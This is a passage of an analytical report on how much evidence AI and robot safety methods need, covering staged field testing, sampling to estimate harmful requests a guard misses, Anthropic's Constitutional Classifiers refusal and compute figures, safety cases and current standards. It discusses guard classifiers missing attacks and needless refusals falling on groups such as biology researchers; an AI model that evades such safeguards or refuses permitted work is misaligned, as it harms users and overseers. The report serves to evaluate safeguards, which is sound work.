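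| Shadow running, in which the method decides but does not act | Flag rates and workload on current inputs | The effects of its interventions |
| Limited release to a few users, robots or sites | Stoppages, complaints and clashes with other safeguards | Rare failures, and conditions at other sites |
| Randomized comparison, with and without the method | The difference that the method makes | Harms that nobody records or that are too rare for the number of trials |
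| Continued monitoring in full use | New kinds of input, wear and the effects of updates | Violations that nobody notices; often the cause of a change |

Replay is most useful for working out what went wrong. In one round on the humanoid robot, Liu and colleagues' filter froze the arm for 61 seconds, until the operator intervened. Running the recorded positions through the same program reproduced the problem. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the other switch, and the program could no longer calculate a constraint there. The arm had not frozen in any of the nine simulated runs with the complete filter, but those runs involved a different task.

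Running a method in shadow mode, where it records its corrections without applying them, can't show what happens after it intervenes. Cui and colleagues ran a simulated robot from the same 46 starting positions, once with a shield in shadow mode and once with the shield in control. The robot succeeded 40 times in shadow mode and 37 times with the shield in control. That difference could easily be chance, but the outcome changed in 13 runs, with eight successes becoming failures and five failures becoming successes. Shadow records alone show how often the shield would have intervened, but not how its interventions would affect those 13 runs.

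Engineers often release new software to a small share of users first and return to the old version if something goes wrong. For this they need a reliable way to notice a decline. Qin and colleagues used simulation to test a check before release and a detector that watched performance afterward, using twelve robot skills that they had deliberately made worse. The check stopped all twelve but also rejected 22.5% of sound candidates. The detector caught nine, and the three it missed all came from the same training run.

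In a randomized comparison, chance decides which users or work shifts get the method, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. The number of trials is the main obstacle. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the method, each group needs about

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% standard. To show that a method halves a rate of 1 in 10,000, each group needs about 470,000 trials. A busy chatbot can supply these in a day. A robot arm that makes one trip a minute, day and night, would take nearly two years to complete both groups. The group without the new method should still have the existing safeguard, because leaving people unprotected for the sake of the comparison would be hard to justify.

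Li and colleagues' published HardFlow experiments used simulated robots, a simulated fluid and stored photographs, so they come before the first of these stages. Replay would be an easy next step. An engineer could take recorded arm and obstacle positions from a factory, run HardFlow on each one, and count the solver failures and late plans. Shadow running on an arm controlled by another planner would then test HardFlow with live sensor data on the robot's own computer. Only a limited release would show whether the arm follows HardFlow's plans closely enough, because a mismatch between the fitted equations and the real motion appears only when the arm moves.

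### Counting the violations that nobody flagged

Reviewers normally read the requests that a guard flags, so they can count its false alarms. In the earlier example, they wouldn't see the five harmful requests per million that the guard missed, and a user who sought a harmful answer has no reason to report getting one. A drop in alarms could therefore mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that more of them are getting past the guard.

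The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of unflagged requests. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the share of misses is below 0.1% by the rule of three. That still allows nearly 1,000 misses per million requests, ten times the total number of harmful requests in the example. To find even one miss on average, the reviewers would have to read almost 200,000 requests. They would also need to be extremely accurate, since wrongly labeling one harmless request in 1,000 would produce about 200 false alarms for each real miss.

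Reviewers can find more misses if they concentrate on requests that the guard found somewhat suspicious. They divide the unflagged requests into groups by the guard's score and read a random sample from each. If group s has N_s requests, and reviewers find x_s harmful ones among the n_s that they read, the estimated number of misses is the sum of

N_s × x_s / n_s

over all the groups. Suppose that 5 million unflagged requests scored just below the threshold and 94 million scored much lower, and that the reviewers read 50,000 from each group. If they find four harmful requests in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 400 misses. But the second group could still contain up to about 5,600, by the rule of three, because it is so large.

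An audit that checks only inputs scored near a guard's decision threshold can miss the guard's confident errors. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, simple word-based classifiers confidently rated 72.2% of unfamiliar attacks as harmless, and such an audit would miss nearly all of these.

A second detector can help estimate how many harmful requests were missed if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful requests among one detector's alarms and 60 among another's, with 50 on both lists. The first detector caught 50 of the second's 60, so if the two work independently, it catches about 50/60 of all harmful requests. This puts the total at 80 × 60 / 50 = 96. The detectors found 90 different requests, so they probably both missed about six. If they tend to miss the same requests, as detectors with similar training data often do, the number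 missed is higher.

Robots need an equivalent check with separate sensors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of the differences between simulated and real robots, notes that exact information about collisions may not be available outside simulation. For example, a robot that can't detect glass won't record how often it nearly hits a glass object. An overhead camera or a contact sensor could record some of what is missing from the robot's log, and staff could review randomly chosen periods as well as those in which the robot reported a problem.

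### Constitutional Classifiers in live use

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for harmful content described in a written "constitution", including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

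*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, scores each answer as the model writes it. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The main text doesn't give the number of queries.

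| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate checks of prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less compute than the first. If 100 in the table corresponds to the 23.7% in the first paper, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a fall of about 87%. But their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

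The first headline figure is also a rate per conversation, while the second is a rate per query. If every query had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, a conversation with eight queries would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one, which is close to the first figure. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, so the rate per conversation is likely lower than 0.4%. Anthropic could make the figures comparable by publishing both rates for both systems on the same traffic.

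In this case, refusal rates were lower on live traffic than on public test data. The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

A refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. At that rate, a system refuses 500 of every million queries. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system refused them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. The mistakes may also fall heavily on a few groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biology made up 1% of queries and accounted for all 500 refusals, biology researchers would have 5% of their queries refused.

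All these figures are Anthropic's own. The company paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a research organization, for attacking various versions. Those attacks tested how well the classifiers resist deliberate misuse, but the paper mentions no outside check of the refusal rates or computing costs. An auditor with access to random samples of refused and accepted queries could check the refusal rate, estimate how many refusals were mistaken, and begin to look for harmful requests that got through.

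## How much evidence different uses call for

How much evidence a safety method needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. The same evidence may be enough for a photo app, where a bad edit wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but far too little for a factory robot, where a bad plan can break someone's arm. Engineers in industries such as rail and nuclear power write a safety case, which sets out the evidence for a particular use.

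### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The definition in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) limits the claim to "a particular application" in a specified environment. A safety case must therefore cover a specific use, such as a robot arm that uses HardFlow to sort parts in one workshop, rather than HardFlow in general.

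Suppose we claim that a robot arm, moving at no more than 250 millimeters per second, will hit someone at the next bench less than once in a stated number of hours. The argument for this claim might have four steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect every person and obstacle within reach | Detection tests in the workshop, with glass and dark clothing included | A new camera, different lighting |
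| The constraint h covers the whole arm and whatever it holds | A review of h, and a margin larger than the worst tracking error | A longer gripper, worn joints |
| No plan that breaks h reaches the motors | A direct check of h on every plan, with logs | A change to the check or to its inputs |
| The arm stops in time when no plan passes | Timed runs on the arm's own computer, measured stopping distances | A slower computer, a heavier load |

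The claim fails if any step fails. Li and colleagues' proof and trials mainly concern the third step, and a direct check of h would support that step even without them. With the check in place, a new base model would not affect the first three steps. It could still affect the fourth by taking longer to produce a plan, and it might make the arm stop so often that the arm became useless.

A safety case also has to address whatever it excludes. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, gives the example of a vehicle whose designers rule out driving in snow (UL, 2023). They must still argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough. An integrator who rules out glass objects near the arm would likewise have to explain how the workshop keeps them out and what the arm does if someone puts down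 a glass jar.

### Why an added component reopens the argument

An approval covers the behavior of a whole system, and people add a safety method to change that behavior. Some of the old test results then describe outputs that the new system no longer produces, so a vendor can't rely on an existing approval just because the base model's parameters haven't changed.

The component can also affect parts of the system that it doesn't control. If the arm can't react to a person until it has a new plan, the extra 0.13 seconds HardFlow takes per plan lets someone walking toward the arm get about 18 centimeters closer. A safety distance that was barely long enough without HardFlow would then be too short.

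Adding a safety component can also introduce new faults. Qin and colleagues found two in the shield that stopped their simulated robots from working. Its forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace, and in one experiment the program checked a fixed point that the robot never occupied. They suggest testing whether the shield permits a movement known to be good and whether the position it receives is the robot's real one. On the task with two arms, the shield monitored only one arm, and 3,973 violations still occurred. This was also the only task on which the robot ever succeeded without the shield, and its success rate fell from 2.0% to zero with it.

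Integrators who reopen the argument don't have to repeat every test. In the workshop example, HardFlow wouldn't affect the evidence that the camera detects people. Integrators can preserve more of the old argument by using the Simplex architecture that Qin and colleagues describe, in which a trusted controller takes over from an unverified one when a monitor detects a problem. If a conventional stop system works regardless of what HardFlow does, the integrator mainly has to show that HardFlow can't disable it, delay it or trigger it constantly.

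Later updates need the same treatment, and small losses can add up. Qin and colleagues' release check accepted a new version if its average reward was within 10% of the current version's. Five successive updates that each lost 9% could all pass, leaving 62% of the original average reward. For a safety case, engineers should compare each update with the version they first approved as well as the previous one.

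### What existing rules ask for

The current rules for industrial robots apply to the whole installation. Part 1 of the standard, *Robotics* (2025) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot together with its tools, workpieces, program and surroundings. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. No vendor can therefore sell a filter that makes any robot fit to work beside people. A user can also be the integrator, so a factory that does its own installation of HardFlow takes on the integrator's work.

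Both parts are written for industrial workplaces with working adults. They exclude service robots, consumer products, medical uses and the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform. A wheeled robot on the crowded factory floor in MIT's example would also need other standards.

Few of the rules set a threshold for passing. UL states that UL 4600 has no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety, and the standard does not cover how much risk society should accept. It requires an independent assessor. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard's content, the assessor need not come from outside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. A later edition gave the assessor a more substantive role.

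ISO's industrial robot standard comes closest to giving a number for how much evidence each use needs. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives the default reliability for some of the functions in Part 2. A protective stop, which halts the machine when a safeguard detects someone, needs performance level d, and an emergency stop needs the less demanding level c. Designers can choose another level if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

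Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. To show this by trials alone, an arm would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure, by the rule of three. Engineers instead rely on duplicate circuits, known failure rates for parts, automatic fault detection and strict software development. That approach suits a stop circuit much better than a neural network with a local solver, which can give a wrong answer while every part is working. It makes sense to have the protective stop perform the safety function and to use HardFlow to make stops less frequent.

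IBF Solutions also reports that both parts became harmonized standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them are now legally presumed to meet the directive requirements that the standards cover.

For language models, the most relevant guidance is *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Under these principles, developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They then list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or review what the developer gathered.

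AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects those tests to a decision. It describes a hypothetical developer who pays people to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. The developer then uses a risk model to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent, and compares the remaining risk with a limit set in advance. This is more useful than a bare success rate, but it depends on estimates of how many attackers there are and how easily they give up, and both are much harder to measure.

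The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more guidance on measurement than on how much evidence is enough. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft voluntary practices for language-model benchmarks, and its *New Report* covers the statistics of such benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, which sets out four stages for organizations to design their own tests. The comment period for that draft ended on 6 October 2026. NIST's *Outline* for a general testing standard puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some aren't mature.

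The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duties, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has defined beforehand. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after sale. The Act itself gives no numbers for any of these requirements.

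The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Act's high-risk duties now begin later than originally planned. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For a robot, the duties also depend on how the amended Act interacts with machinery law. Most ordinary chatbots and photo editors are not high-risk.

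A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, and whoever makes the change can take on the provider's duties. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on retraining, so a plug-and-play method isn't automatically exempt. Suppose a provider has already assessed an arm with HardFlow for up to ten pillars. Adding a seventh probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but removing the fence and letting people in would change the intended purpose.

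These documents leave gaps where someone adds a method, or gives it a new constraint, after approval.

| Rule or guidance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Its scope includes updates and upgrades, but doesn't single out components that take new constraints during use |
| ISO 10218 | AI is not among the main changes in the 2025 edition, and neither part's contents list a test for learned planners |
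| AISI's principles | They cover deliberate misuse, so accidents and robot collisions fall outside them; the five steps don't ask about overhead or needless refusals |
| NIST's drafts | They concern how to test AI in general and set no minimum evidence for an added safeguard |
| EU AI Act | It doesn't settle whether each new constraint is a substantial modification |

A chatbot operator may find more guidance on testing the model than on testing its filter. A best-practice document on AI evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusals.

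### Who should bear the burden of proof

Some people argue that an imperfect safeguard is better than none, so demanding field data before using one only delays protection. Others reply that a claimed guarantee leads people to use systems where they otherwise wouldn't. A single calculation can include both effects.

Let N₀ be the number of times people use a system without the safeguard, and p₀ the chance of harm each time. With the safeguard, these become N₁ and p₁. Total harm falls only if

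N₁ × p₁ < N₀ × p₀,

which means that use must grow by a smaller factor than the one by which the safeguard cuts the risk. Agarwal's shield cut a physical arm's contacts with a moving hazard by a factor of about 3.7. If that held in regular use, a laboratory already running the arm near such hazards would have fewer contacts with the shield unless it ran the arm more than 3.7 times as often.

The first argument applies well to a filter for a chatbot already in use, because adding the filter will lead few people to use the chatbot more. The guard in the earlier example catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests in a million. On a service with a million requests a day, waiting 90 days for field data would let through 8,550 harmful requests that the guard could have caught.

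But the guard would also flag about 900,000 harmless requests in those 90 days. If every flag means a refusal, releasing the guard early could do more harm than waiting. A few days in shadow mode would show the operator how many flags to expect. So the operator needs evidence before release that the guard won't do much harm, but can measure how much it helps afterward.

The operator also has to keep its existing safeguards. If human reviewers catch 97 of every 100 harmful requests, replacing them with a guard that catches 95 raises misses from three to five. A vendor's claim of a guarantee makes such a replacement more tempting.

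The first argument does not apply to a robot that people may approach only because it has a filter. Suppose a fence currently keeps everyone away from the arm, and the filter would replace it. The filter should then be compared with the fence. N₀ × p₀ is close to zero with the fence in place, so almost any failure rate after its removal increases the total harm from collisions. The shield that helped in the laboratory would still have let the arm touch the hazard in about one run in five.

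The fence could also lead to back injuries if it keeps the robot from helping with heavy castings, because workers would have to lift them by hand. The comparison should include those injuries, but it still requires a credible estimate of the robot's injury rate before people go near it. The company proposing the change is best placed to provide that estimate, and its workers would be the ones harmed if it made a mistake.

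Who has to provide evidence first therefore depends on whether the use would go ahead without the method. If it would, modest evidence can justify a careful release, but if the use is acceptable only because of the method, the evidence has to come first. Under the EU's definition of a substantial modification, a new intended purpose is similarly grounds for a new assessment.

### Minimum evidence for three uses

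The minimums below are this report's own synthesis; no standard or law sets them. The last column gives the rule or argument behind each row's entries.

| Evidence | Research prototype | Text product with reversible errors | Robot near people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Assumptions in a form that others can check | None, unless the vendor claims a guarantee | A check of every plan, a margin for motion errors, and a tested fallback | A proof holds only under its assumptions; most harmful text has no formula; UL includes inaccurate simulation models in the safety case |
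| Trials | The number of independent trials, with a 95% limit on the failure rate | Enough to meet a limit set in advance, on both harmful and harmless requests | Separate tests of sensing, planning, motion and stopping, then complete trips from varied starts | A clean record from a few trials proves little; the EU AI Act requires thresholds defined beforehand for high-risk systems; trials alone can't establish ISO's level d |
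| New constraints | Several that nobody used for tuning, with the worst result shown | A test of each new rule before release, or at least 59 unseen rules without a failure if customers add their own | A fixed range of permitted constraints, with a new assessment outside it | A claim about new constraints needs a sample of constraints; ISO validates a particular application |
| Replication | Public code and settings | Attacks by outsiders, with their time and access stated | An assessor from outside the development team, and tests on the installed robot | Developers can miss their own errors; AISI recommends third parties; UL 4600 requires an independent assessor |
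| Cost | Time with and without the method on the same hardware | Delays and needless refusals at the settings that gave the safety rate | The slowest runs on the robot's own computer, and the safety rate with deadlines enforced | Buyers need the added cost; a filter can refuse too much; a late plan can be unsafe |
| Field data | None, if the authors claim only laboratory results | Shadow running, a limited release, and regular samples of unflagged requests | Replay and shadow running before people come near, then a limited release with the protective stop active | A prototype protects nobody yet; a text filter can prove its benefit in use; a robot that depends on its filter can't wait for injuries |

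The figure of 59 in the middle column applies when the tested rules are a random sample of what customers will write. A company that offers only three fixed rules can instead test those three thoroughly and tell customers that the results don't cover any others.

The columns depend on the harm an error can do, not on the type of technology. A chatbot that suggests birthday messages belongs in the middle column. One that tells nurses what dose of a medicine to give needs evidence closer to what the robot needs, because a nurse may act on a wrong dose before anyone can correct it. If a pharmacist checks every dose before a patient receives it, errors become easier to reverse and the requirements can be lower. The safety case then depends on the pharmacist's check, so the hospital would have to reopen the case before dropping the check.
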